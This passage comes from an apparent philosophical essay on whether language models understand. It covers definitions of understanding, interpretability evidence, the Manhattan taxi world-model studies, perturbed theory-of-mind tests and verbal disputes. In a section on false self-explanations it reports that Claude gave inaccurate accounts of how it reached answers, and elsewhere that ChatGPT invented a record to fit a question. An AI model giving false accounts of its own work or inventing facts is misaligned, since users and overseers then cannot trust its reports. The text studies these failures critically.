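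If this is right, we can't ask whether *the* mechanism behind an answer amounts to understanding. Queloz and Beckmann propose a definition that doesn't assume a single mechanism. Under their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case when the case correctly activates sound circuitry, and that circuitry produces and controls the output. Circuitry is sound for a task, to some degree, if its internal states match the relevant parts of the subject and the connections between them, the match isn't accidental, and relying on it would give correct answers across a stated range of cases.

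The definition contains four requirements:

- The model must have sound circuitry for the task.
- The case must activate it. Some of the arithmetic mechanisms in Llama-3, for example, respond only to numbers in a limited range.
- The model must apply it correctly. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas studied a network that other researchers had trained on the turns of taxi journeys in Manhattan, and recovered an accurate street map from its activations. On unusually long trips and forced detours, the network sometimes lost its place on the map and made impossible turns.
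- The circuitry must control the output. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly checks whether a syllogism is valid, but other mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the premises can outweigh it. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument that begins "All apples are vegetations".

They also separate the depth of a model's understanding, meaning how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its hold, meaning how reliably the model uses that circuitry. The taxi network's map gives it a deeper understanding than its driving suggests, but the network doesn't use the map reliably on unusual journeys. A conversation or an exam can't easily distinguish deep understanding with a weak hold from shallow understanding with a firm one, since both produce patchy results.

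Under this definition, Claude understands what it is doing when it adds 36 and 59 if its two pathways together are sound for sums of that kind, even though each is too crude to be sound alone. Denying that Claude understands because it uses a rough estimate would commit what Queloz and Beckmann call the heuristic exclusion fallacy. They would assess the capacity to explain addition separately.

They warn against a second mistake, the localisation fallacy. Suppose researchers find a sound circuit for addition and later see the model add without using it. They would be wrong to conclude from this that the model didn't understand those sums, because it may have used another sound circuit. This inference is a lack argument about the inside of the model, and it fails because the unused circuit wasn't necessary.

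The definition combines the two methods. As in the condition-based method, its four requirements are each necessary, and together sufficient, for understanding in a given case. But it doesn't require any particular mechanism, and a judge has to apply it to one task and one range of cases at a time. A model could understand two-digit addition under this definition and not understand multiplication, or understand it only when it has room to write out intermediate steps. New findings could undermine the evidence that the requirements are met, and also the trust that a favourable verdict supports.

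The proposal is best read as an explication in Carnap's sense. It is meant to help people such as doctors decide when to rely on a model's answer, which is also why Queloz and Beckmann deny that the question is merely verbal. A pocket calculator seems to meet the four requirements for addition. This is not a problem if the aim is to decide what to trust, since we do trust calculators, but it suggests that the new concept differs noticeably from the ordinary concept of understanding.

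### Fractured understanding

Freeborn describes much the same mixture and calls it fractured understanding. His own account of what he calls systematic understanding has four criteria. A system understands some property of a target to the extent that

1. it contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target,
2. the model tracks the property without memorising it,
3. stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect the parts of the model to the target, and
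4. the system can use the model to work out, at least approximately, what the property is.

The bridge principles include how the system turns text into tokens and scores into an answer. He therefore applies the criteria to the whole working system, not just the trained network. A researcher's probe isn't part of that system. The probe may show that Othello-GPT represents the board, but the model has to use that representation without the probe's help, and the experiments on altered boards indicate that it does.

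Freeborn suggests checking the second criterion by changing details that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the answer stays the same. A chatbot that understands why ice floats should give the same answer whether the ice is in a glass or a bucket. He also expects that if a system isn't memorising, its internal description won't keep growing in proportion to the number of examples.

Freeborn thinks deep learning systems often meet these criteria, but their understanding tends to be a patchwork of pieces that work locally. He contrasts this with an ideal of scientific understanding, in which a few principles cover many cases. *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* gives three reasons to expect a patchwork. Large networks can fit the same data in many ways, and most of these aren't unified. Training makes small improvements, which tend to reach a local fix before a general rule.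 Once a patchwork predicts well enough, ordinary training does little to reorganise the network.

The adding network moved beyond its patchwork because weight decay kept pushing it towards a simpler solution and modular addition has a simple rule that it could represent. LLMs usually learn arithmetic without a similar pressure specific to arithmetic, and Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that LLMs use a "bag of heuristics" for it. This comparison supports Freeborn's explanation but doesn't isolate the cause, since the two kinds of model also differ in size, training data and how they represent numbers. The shared adding mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B also suggests that general training can produce more unity than Freeborn expects, though he says only that fragmentation is the tendency.

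Queloz and Beckmann object to the word "fractured" because it suggests that something whole has broken. They say that having many mechanisms can make a model more accurate, as when Claude's two pathways correct each other, and more robust, as when GPT-2 keeps working after losing a component. Freeborn mainly worries that if different pieces cover different regions of input, a small change can move a question from a piece that handles it well to one that doesn't. Both views can be right about the same model, since it may survive damage to its parts because they duplicate one another and still fail on an unusual question because none of them covers it.

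Much of Freeborn's disagreement with Queloz and Beckmann comes from measuring models against different standards. Freeborn requires a unified theory, so a patchwork falls short even when all its answers are correct. He accepts that most human understanding falls short too, for example when people catch a ball or learn to speak. Queloz and Beckmann require only that some sound combination of mechanisms reliably controls the answer.

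Freeborn seems to disagree with Queloz and Beckmann about size. Freeborn says that adding parameters won't be enough to unify the patchwork, because it only makes the patchwork larger. Queloz and Beckmann cite research suggesting that larger networks tend to generalise better, partly because they are more likely to settle on simple solutions and partly because they have room to develop circuits for rare tasks. This research counts only partly against Freeborn's pessimism, because it doesn't show that large models unify what they have learned.

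### Whether interpretability can reveal a mind

Cappelen and Dever doubt that interpretability research can reveal mental states. We have some reason to share the doubt, because we learn what people believe by listening to them and watching what they do, rather than by examining their neurons, and people were good at this long before neurons were discovered. Even with a complete wiring diagram of someone's brain, we couldn't tell from the diagram alone that she understands inheritance tax. We would first need to know which patterns of wiring go with understanding, which raises the problem of the criterion again.

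The same problem arises with LLMs. When researchers call a direction in a model's activations "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", they label it by the inputs that activate it. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a sceptic who compares Othello-GPT to a climate model. A suitable program could find the jet stream in the climate model's numbers, but we wouldn't say that the climate model understands jet streams.

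They give three replies about Othello-GPT. First, simple probes can read the board, so extracting the information doesn't require a complex decoder. Second, the directions for neighbouring squares lie near one another, so the layout inside the model resembles the real board. Third, changing the internal board changes the model's moves. The third reply is the strongest because it shows that the model uses the information. The second is weaker, as they partly admit, because Li and colleagues saw a fainter version of the same layout when they trained probes on random data derived from the moves.

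These replies show that Othello-GPT isn't just continuing familiar strings of moves, which was the main rival explanation of its success. They don't show that using an internal board is understanding, since a conventional Othello program also stores the board and uses it to choose every move. But by ruling out a rival explanation, interpretability can make it more likely that a model understands, even without revealing mental states directly.

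Cappelen and Dever's doubt is therefore a good reason not to treat a circuit diagram as proof of understanding, but the diagram still matters because it can undercut the evidence from a conversation.

### The limits of current methods

There are also practical reasons for caution. Sparse autoencoders may not find the features that a model really uses. They can split one feature into several, or find a feature that misses cases it should cover, and some of what they find may be a statistical accident. To trace an answer, as in the preeclampsia case, researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable approximation. The resulting diagram starts with millions of connections, which researchers prune to a small number. Whatever the approximation misses goes into error terms that nobody can interpret. Each diagram also covers only one prompt.

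Most of the detailed findings come from small or older models. Othello-GPT predicts only Othello moves, and the adding network does only one kind of sum. Frontier models are far too large for anyone to analyse completely, and they can memorise more.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that if a small network of this type can develop a general procedure, a larger one should be able to as well. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a particular frontier model has developed one for chemistry or law. The adding network also developed its procedure only under training conditions chosen to encourage it.

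Their better reply is that researchers don't need to take apart the whole model to judge how it handles one type of task. They can look for the relevant structure in its activations, alter it and see whether the answers change as they should. If they can't look inside, they can still test the model on unfamiliar cases, changing first the details that shouldn't affect its answers and then those that should. Developers increasingly include some internal evidence in the documents they publish with new models, but they choose which tasks to examine, so that evidence may be selective.

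If researchers inspect part of a model and find a sound procedure that controls its answers to a certain kind of question, they have good evidence that the model meets Queloz and Beckmann's requirements for those questions. If they find none, the model may still have a procedure that their tools missed, or several that work only in combination. To show that a model has no sound circuitry for a task, they would have to search all of it with tools that could recognise whatever was there. Current methods can't do that for a frontier model, so a lack argument that depends on the absence of the right internal structure is much harder to establish than a claim that the structure is present.

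## How each method treats mistakes

Suppose the chatbot that explained why ice floats also says that a full glass of water overflows when its ice cube melts. This is wrong, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into exactly that amount. Under the condition-based method, the mistake shows a lack of understanding only if understanding requires making no mistakes, or at least never contradicting oneself, and no physics teacher meets that condition. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's looser pass mark allows a ridiculous answer to slightly fewer than one question in 1,000. One mistake isn't enough to fail the chatbot, so the examiner has to ask many more questions before reaching a verdict.

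Under the evidence-based method, a mistake lowers our confidence that someone understands if people who don't understand are more likely to make it than people who do. Some mistakes lower it far more than others. Cappelen and Dever compare someone who adds 3,477 and 2,508 and gets 5,975, which is ten too low, with someone who says that 1 + 1 is 3. Suppose people who can add get the long sum wrong 10% of the time, and people who can't add get it wrong 99% of the time. The mistake then divides the odds that someone can add by about ten. Many people who can't add still know what 1 + 1 is, so suppose they get it wrong only 20% of the time, and people who can add get it wrong once in 10,000 times. That mistake then divides the odds by 2,000.

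### Competence and performance

Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, linguists and psychologists have distinguished competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define both terms to fit machines as well as people. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Cheating can let a student perform well in an exam without competence, and panic can make a competent student perform badly.

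Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers usually apply this distinction to LLMs only when a model does well, by asking whether it has the competence or has found a shortcut. When a model does badly, researchers seldom ask whether something kept it from using a competence it has.

The phrase "under ideal conditions" is open to abuse because a defender can blame any failure on the conditions. The defender should therefore name the obstacle, so that someone can remove it and see whether performance improves. If a student fails a problem in her head but solves it as soon as she has pen and paper, we have good reason to blame her memory rather than her mathematics.

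### The performance–existence fallacy

Cappelen and Dever say that people commit the performance–existence fallacy when they take a system's poor performance as a sign that it can't think or use language. They point out that children give irrelevant answers, make things up and burst into tears because an imaginary friend told them to, but nobody doubts that children have minds. They also imagine aliens with perfect recall who conclude that humans have no minds because humans can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago.

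Cappelen and Dever's definition of the fallacy is too broad, because poor performance often is evidence that a capacity is missing. They accept this later, when they say that a runner who never finishes a mile in under ten minutes is hard to describe as Olympic-calibre. The fallacy is better defined as treating poor performance as proof that a capacity is missing, or as inferring from one missing skill that the whole mind is missing.

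The examples are also better evidence that a chatbot has a mind than that it understands a particular subject. A child who says that ice floats because it is cold has beliefs and a mind, but doesn't understand why ice floats. Someone who sticks with bad investments because of what he has already spent on them must have desires and intentions, as Cappelen and Dever say. But he doesn't seem to understand sunk costs, at least when his own money is involved.

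### Learning Manhattan from directions

The most detailed dispute about what a system's mistakes show concerns taxi routes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network that gives good directions has learned the street map. They used records of Manhattan taxi rides and a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street to generate three sets of routes: the shortest routes, the shortest routes after random changes to each street's length, and random walks. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N" or "SW". They trained separate networks, built like GPT-2, to predict the next direction, and never gave the networks a map. The training data included 2.9 million shortest routes and 91 million random walks.

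The networks did very well at first. Almost every turn they predicted followed a real street. For pairs of intersections that weren't in the training data, between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid. The network trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argue that making legal moves is weak evidence of a map. In their version of Connect Four, the board has seven columns and 1,000 rows, and players keep dropping discs until it is full. The only illegal move is to add a disc to a full column, so a program that picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions without keeping track of the board.

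They therefore devised stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network with an accurate map should accept the same continuations after both. On this test, where the true map scores 1, the random-walk network scored 0.50 and the shortest-route network 0.10. Another test checked whether a network accepts different continuations at different intersections. The random-walk network was almost perfect at this, but the shortest-route network did badly.

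The researchers also drew a map from the random-walk network's routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections, adding a false street only when no real one could account for a turn. The map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. To test whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

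Finally, they introduced detours. Each turn the network chose had some chance of being replaced with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Network trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

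A driver who knows the streets can cope with an occasional closed road, so the first row is strong evidence that the shortest-route network didn't know the streets. The second row is harder to interpret. Vafa and colleagues concluded that all their networks were very far from recovering the true map, but the random-walk network handled detours surprisingly well for a network with an incoherent map.

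### What later studies found

Later researchers suspected that some of the failures had other causes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeats the experiment with networks that had many more layers than Vafa and colleagues' smaller one. It also uses test routes that require planning no further ahead than the training routes did, because a failure to plan could look like a faulty map.

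In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) then looked inside the original random-walk network and found the accurate map described earlier. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's activations at least 90% of the time that the taxi was there. The network also used this information. In 200 trials, they changed the network's internal representation of the taxi's position to a different intersection one move from the destination. In 93% of the trials, the network chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position, which it never did without the change.

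The network made mistakes because it misrepresented the taxi's current intersection. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activation space, so their representations overlap. When the taxi is late in a long ride but still far from its destination, the signal for its current position weakens, and a different intersection can become more active than the right one. The network may then choose a turn that exists at the other intersection but not where the taxi is. Situations late in a long ride and far from the destination made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the positions in one of the tests.

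To test whether the network failed because it lost track of its position, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened its representation of the correct position after every move. The share of ordinary routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. On a severe detour test, which usually forced the network to take the legal turn it had rated lowest, the success rate rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Losing track of its position therefore explains some of the network's failures, but more than a quarter of the detour routes still failed after the correction.

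Vafa and colleagues showed that errors scattered at random wouldn't produce a map as tangled as the one drawn from the random-walk network. But they didn't test errors that occur mainly on long rides far from the destination, which is where this network tends to lose track of its location. A network with an accurate map could therefore produce the tangled drawing too, so the drawing is much weaker evidence against an accurate map than it seemed.

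For the two networks trained on the shortest routes, however, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read off only 12.7% of intersections in one and 17.1% in the other, which had learned from the altered street lengths. Vafa and colleagues had identified these networks' positions correctly in more than 90% of examples, but they measured average accuracy across examples, not how many intersections could be read reliably. The internal evidence therefore supports the original verdict for these two networks.

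Under the condition-based method, the random-walk network passes if the condition is having an accurate map, but fails if the condition is being able to use that map reliably on any route. With the evidence-based method, we can say more specifically that the network probably represents Manhattan's streets well, but that we shouldn't trust its directions on long rides with many forced turns.

### Small changes to familiar problems

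In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman altered standard tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. In one standard test, a character finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the reader has to say what she thinks is inside. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the character could see the popcorn, but a version of GPT-3 still answered that she believed the bag was full of chocolate. According to de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Ullman concluded that the model had no real understanding of the principle behind the tests.

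That was a reasonable conclusion about that model. A system that works out beliefs from what people see should find the transparent bag easy, while one that continues a familiar story will probably write "chocolate". But the conclusion may not apply to later models. De Haan and colleagues retested the idea on models trained to write out a chain of thought before answering, including GPT-5 and Claude. Ullman's problems have been online since 2023 and may be in the training data, so the team wrote a new problem for each of his alterations. The reasoning models were consistently more robust to such changes.

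De Haan and colleagues think these models have become more reliable at finding the right solution rather than acquired a fundamentally new kind of reasoning about minds. Their comparison doesn't establish this, since Claude was the only model whose reasoning they could switch off entirely. If they are right, some earlier failures may have been failures of performance, because the older models could sometimes reach the right answer, but not reliably.

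Cappelen and Dever discuss a similar failure with a well-known puzzle. A farmer has to take a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river in a boat that holds only one of them, and he can't leave the fox with the chicken or the chicken with the grain. When they told ChatGPT that the boat was big enough for everything, it still described the usual series of crossings. When they told it to read carefully and not to assume it knew the puzzle, it put everything in the boat at once. They compare ChatGPT to an inattentive student who answers the question he expected.

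This comparison is plausible, but the instruction also hints that something in the puzzle has changed. One could check by giving ChatGPT the same instruction with the original puzzle. If it gives the usual solution, it is probably reading the details, but if it puts everything in the small boat, it is only reacting to the hint. Cappelen and Dever also tried a version in which the grain eats the fox, which has no solution. ChatGPT kept proposing new plans however often they pointed out the problem, whereas an inattentive student would surely have noticed it eventually.

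The cause of a failure can also limit what it shows. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered correctly 79% of the time when asked for a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, but only 33% of the time when given the parent's name, such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and asked for the child. They call this the Reversal Curse. They also found that models can infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the first statement is in the prompt, so the difficulty seems to be in retrieving the fact from what the model learned in training, not in making the inference. People have some of the same trouble, and might well remember the name of a film star's mother when asked for it but not recognise it when they hear it.

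### Two anthropocentric errors

Millière and Rathkopf describe two ways of judging LLMs unfairly by human standards. The first, auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when it may instead be caused by auxiliary factors, which affect performance but aren't part of the competence being tested.

Sometimes a test requires an extra skill. We could test whether a model knows English grammar by asking it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied." But that also tests whether it can judge sentences explicitly. Hu and Frank instead compared the probabilities that models assigned to the two sentences, and the models often did better than when they were asked directly. In another study, people beat models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had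 received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. After he added a few examples to the prompt, the models did at least as well as people.

A model may also fail because it gets too little computation. One experimental model can run extra internal steps before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the "___ were too big". It preferred "jars" with few steps and "glow sticks" with more. Competing processes inside a model can also harm its performance, as when the adding network's memorised answers interfered with the general procedure it had already built.

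It isn't always clear which demands are auxiliary. Webb and colleagues found that LLMs did at least as well as the average person on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (MNQ). Lewis and Mitchell then gave the models a scrambled alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which LLMs do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet.

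If a model solves the scrambled puzzles once it has a counting tool, its earlier failures are weak evidence that it can't reason by analogy. If it still fails, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation becomes more likely. If reasoning by analogy included counting, a person who solves the ordinary puzzles but loses count in the scrambled ones would also lack that ability.

Millière and Rathkopf call the other error mechanistic chauvinism, which is assuming that an LLM isn't really competent if it succeeds by a method that people don't use. They think competence depends on whether the method is general and flexible. A model that relies on a table of memorised sums isn't competent at addition, because the table is useless for new sums, but a model that uses a general procedure can be, even if no human adds that way.

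One objection is that human thinking is the right standard because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. The reply is that human abilities are a good place to start looking, but shouldn't serve as necessary conditions. For example, defining addition as something neurons do would rule out addition by computers before we had studied any.

This is a good reply to someone who rejects a method just because it isn't human. But an unfamiliar method still affects how much we should infer from a success. Claude's two-pathway method for adding 36 and 59 may stop working on longer sums, whereas a child using the school method can usually go on to them. We should find out where Claude's method stops working before we dismiss it or trust it as we would trust the child.

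### Correct answers with false explanations

Claude also described the school method when researchers asked how it had added the numbers. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, looks for similar mismatches in tasks with measurable results. In one task, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to make programs run faster by changing how a compiler (software that turns source code into machine instructions) handled them. At each step it read some measurements, stated a hypothesis, chose a change and saw the result. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but the measurements matched its explanations only 41% of the time. For example, it tried to speed up one program by reducing how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory. The program ran about 1% faster at best, but the rate of those failures hardly changed.

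In the other task, Claude adjusted the training settings of a small image-recognition network. The results were reversed. Claude's explanations matched the measurements 90% of the time, and its changes helped 60% of the time. Chacón Sartori suggests that the reversal is related to how much of the underlying process Claude could observe.

The study is too weak to support this suggestion. The two tasks differ in many other ways, and the results for training settings seem to come from only ten steps. In a further experiment on the compiler task, the average success rate was 33% at one setting and 20% at another, which is hard to reconcile with 72%. The study also counted an explanation as correct if the predicted measurement changed, even if it changed for a different reason. The individual examples are still useful because they show that a change can work when its explanation is wrong. A correct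 explanation with a change that fails is less damaging to a claim of understanding, since a doctor can understand a disease she can't cure.

Chacón Sartori proposes that understanding requires coherent explanations that fit the facts, and actions that result from those explanations. By that standard, Claude doesn't understand how it adds, but an experienced craftsman who chooses the right place to strike the chisel and can't say why doesn't understand where to strike it either.

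People also misreport their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson reviewed many such cases in 1977. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and hardly any of them thought position had affected their choice. Their explanations are poor evidence of how they chose, but we don't conclude from this that they don't understand stockings.

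The illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work, is a different kind of failure. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after writing out explanations of how the devices work. Most of them could use a zip, but they couldn't explain it as well as they had thought. The models in the Potemkin study had nearly the opposite problem, since they usually defined a concept correctly but often couldn't apply it.

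### Whether the pattern of errors matters

These comparisons show that understanding can't require accuracy or truthful self-explanation in every case, unless we are willing to say that people don't understand things either. But a sceptic can accept that everyone makes mistakes and still argue that models make the kinds that show a lack of understanding, and the comparisons don't rule that out.

Cappelen and Dever consider two versions of this objection. The first is that some answers are so far from correct that they cast doubt on everything else the system has said. If someone says that the capital of Missouri is St. Louis, we assume he has confused the state's best-known city with its capital. If he says "grilled cheese sandwiches", we wonder whether he understood the question. The second is that models fail at tasks that should be easy for anyone with the relevant ability, such as noticing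 that a boat is big enough.

Cappelen and Dever reply that a strange mistake is less worrying once we can explain it. When they asked ChatGPT for the record for crossing the English Channel on foot, it gave them a detailed account of a man walking across at low tide. The question presupposes that someone has done it, and they suggest that the model was so inclined to comply that it produced an answer anyway. They also compare such failures to an optical illusion in which a hollow mask of a face seems to bulge outwards. Human vision works well in a world where most objects are convex, and we don't say that people can't see because a mask fools them. An LLM's training may similarly determine which conditions are normal for it.

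The taxi network supports this reply, because researchers could identify which rides were abnormal for it by counting how often they occurred in training. Without an independent measure like that, a defender could call any conditions abnormal just because the model failed in them.

But even if every strange mistake has an explanation, the pattern of mistakes still affects what we can infer from a model's successes. People who can solve a hard problem can usually solve easier ones, so if a student solves a difficult river-crossing puzzle, we can safely assume that she could also solve a trivial version where the boat holds everything. That assumption fails for a model that solves the difficult puzzle but not the trivial one, so we can infer less from each of its correct answers about how it would do on other questions.

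This often calls for a narrower verdict rather than a negative one. In another of Cappelen and Dever's examples, a gang's safecracker fails to open a safe. If he can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones, the gang can still plan robberies that avoid biometric locks. If nobody can tell in advance which locks he can open, he is much less useful, even if he opens just as many. A chatbot that reliably understands floating ice but not melting ice is like the safecracker whose failures are predictable, because its user can learn which questions to ask it.

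The table applies both methods to four results discussed so far.

| Result | Condition-based method | Evidence-based method | What would change the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fluent, correct explanation | Shows understanding only if explaining correctly is sufficient. If the ability to apply the explanation is also necessary, the question stays open. | Gives weak support, because the training text may contain the explanation. | Success on new cases would strengthen the support. Failure on them, or finding the same explanation in the training text, would weaken it. |
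| Failure on a reworded problem | Rules out understanding only if getting every version right is necessary. | Counts against understanding, especially if the new version is easy. | The failure would count for less if the model succeeded once someone removed a specific obstacle, and for more if it kept failing. |
| Success by an unusual method | Rules out understanding if the human method is necessary. Shows understanding if a reliable, general method is sufficient. | Supports understanding of the kinds of problem the method can solve. | Tests might show that the method fails on slightly different problems, or that it also works on much harder ones. |
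| A correct answer with a false account of how the system reached it | Rules out understanding if a true account is necessary. If only a sound procedure is required, the false account doesn't matter. | The answer still counts in favour, but the system's explanations of itself count for little. | Tracing the answer might show that the real procedure was sound, or that the system had only recalled the answer. |

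## Why the disagreement persists

Language-processing researchers split almost evenly in a 2022 survey that asked whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language. About 245 said yes and 235 said no. The statement they judged, which Mitchell and Krakauer quote, allowed the model as much data and computing power as it needed, so someone who thought that every model of 2022 understood nothing could still agree with it. It also required understanding only "in some non-trivial sense", and each respondent had to choose the sense. Two researchers who expected exactly the same behaviour from a future model could have answered differently because only one of them thought accurate paraphrase was non-trivial. The even split therefore doesn't show how far they disagreed about what models can do. The answers are also four years old, and many leading models no longer learn from text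 alone.

Surveys of the public have often asked about consciousness, and the wording matters there too. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports a 2024 study in which 67% of 300 Americans attributed some possibility of conscious experience to ChatGPT. The headline is stronger than that finding, because the 67% would include anyone who thought it very unlikely but not impossible that ChatGPT was conscious. Such a person could also think ChatGPT far less conscious than any human.

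### The same behaviour under different words

In a study published in *Cognition* in October 2026, Louis Longin, Ophelia Deroy and colleagues directly tested how much the choice of word matters. According to SciTechDaily's *AI May Seem Human-Like, but That Doesn’t Mean People Think It’s Conscious*, some participants read short scenarios about an artificial agent that reacted more or less strongly to things such as sounds and other people's emotions. Others read the same scenarios about a human. The participants then rated how conscious, or how aware, the character was of its surroundings.

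Stronger reactions raised the ratings of both humans and machines. But when asked about consciousness, participants rated even the most responsive machine below the least responsive human. The gap was much smaller when they were asked about awareness, though Exame's *IA pode agir como gente* (2026) reports that humans still scored higher at the highest levels of responsiveness. The article gives the total as 1,092 British participants in five experiments.

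People's judgments of awareness can change when they are also asked a related question. *Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems*, a preprint on four similar studies with 719 participants, found that people who rated only awareness gave higher ratings to more sensitive agents, both human and machine. When people also rated consciousness, their awareness ratings for machines levelled off, and they judged the most sensitive machines less aware than humans who behaved the same way.

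None of these experiments measured judgments of understanding. Such judgments might mostly follow behaviour, as ratings of awareness did, or machines might get much lower ratings because they are machines, as they did for consciousness. Researchers could find out by describing a chatbot and a student who give the same explanation of why ice floats, then asking people how well each understands it. The result would show how people use the word "understand", but it wouldn't establish whether the chatbot understands.

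The participants weren't necessarily confused, since someone can consistently think that a machine detects a sound but experiences nothing. The study shows that people with the same information about behaviour can reach different verdicts because they are answering slightly different questions. Specialists don't always draw the line in the same place as the public. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, treats "consciousness" and "awareness" as synonyms, so he would presumably give one answer where Longin's participants gave two.

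### Barring the disputed word

William James described campers arguing about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The squirrel is on a tree trunk, and as the man walks round the tree, the squirrel moves so that the tree is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if this means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel's belly faces him the whole time. The campers agreed about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment, so they could disagree only about the meaning of "round".

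In his 2011 paper "Verbal Disputes", David Chalmers turns this into a method. We bar the disputed word and see whether the two sides still disagree about any part of the original dispute. If they do, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word.

Suppose Maya says that a chatbot understands why ice floats, and Tom says that it doesn't. We forbid them to use "understand" or synonyms such as "grasp". Then we ask them how many of 100 unfamiliar questions about floating the chatbot would get right, whether its answers depend on an internal representation of density, and whether it experiences anything. If Maya expects 90 right answers and Tom expects 40, they have a real disagreement, which they can quickly settle by asking the chatbot the questions. If they agree on all three points and can't think of another question that divides them, their dispute was only about the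 word "understand".

Millière and Buckner think authors in different disciplines risk talking past one another because they use words such as "understanding" and "reasoning" differently. In *On General Language Understanding* (2023), for example, Schlangen distinguishes understanding as a symptom, which reflects an inner state, from understanding as a signal, which offers a social commitment. When a clinic's receptionist says "I understand, I'll cancel your appointment", she takes responsibility for cancelling it, and the patient can complain if she doesn't. Schlangen suggests that LLMs may be able to *model* language understanding but not to understand language. An engineer who uses "understanding" only for the symptom could agree with Schlangen about everything LLMs do and still say that they understand.

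Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, propose that we stop evaluating consciousness in artificial systems and evaluate awareness instead, which they define by a system's abilities to process, store and use information for goal-directed action. Awareness in this sense is much easier to test. But someone who asked about consciousness because she wanted to know whether a machine could suffer wouldn't learn that from a high awareness score.

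Chalmers allows for this problem. He thinks some concepts are so basic that we have no simpler words for restating a dispute about them, and consciousness is a plausible example. Most of what people mean by "understands" can be restated in terms of explanations, abilities and internal models. But if Tom thinks understanding includes a kind of experience, barring the word will leave him and Maya with a disagreement about experience, which may be no easier to resolve.

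### Arguing over how to use the word

People can keep arguing after they discover that they use a word differently. In 1999 the sports network ESPN ranked the racehorse Secretariat 35th among the greatest North American athletes of the century. Those who objected knew how fast he had run, but they thought "athlete" shouldn't cover horses, and they cared because the title is an honour. The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, because the two sides appear to be arguing about a horse but are negotiating how to use a word.

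We can check whether Maya and Tom are doing the same by offering them two new words. One means "can explain the subject and apply the explanation", and the other means "can do this and has the relevant experience". If they adopt the new words and lose interest in the argument, it was merely verbal. If each insists on keeping plain "understands" for one of the two meanings, they disagree about usage, and it helps to ask what worries them. Tom may worry that parents will trust a tutoring program because its advertisement says it "understands your child", and Maya may worry that a school will reject a useful program because a critic says it "only predicts words".

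SciTechDaily quotes Bahador Bahrami, a senior author on the *Cognition* study, as saying that companies and journalists often use hyped descriptions of AI models, and that the choice of language matters. Deroy offers a milder explanation, that we may use mental terms for AI only because we lack better ones.

Measurements alone can't settle a dispute about how to use a word, but people can still give reasons for using it one way or another. Zoologists had a good reason to stop calling whales fish, and a definition of understanding can be better or worse for deciding which answers to trust. A reason that is good for one purpose may be bad for another, so the same people might sensibly use the word one way in a hospital and another in a philosophy class.

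### Different starting points

Two people can mean the same thing by "understands", see the same answers, reason correctly, and still disagree because they started with different expectations. In the earlier example, three independent right answers raised the teacher's credence that the chatbot understood why ice floats from 0.2 to 0.87. A colleague who began at 0.01 and gave the answers the same weight would reach only 0.21.

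But their disagreement should shrink as they see more evidence. After three more independent right answers, the teacher's credence is above 0.99 and her colleague's is 0.88. If his credence hardly moves, his low starting point isn't the main explanation. He probably thinks that a system without understanding would answer just as well, in which case no number of right answers will make them agree.

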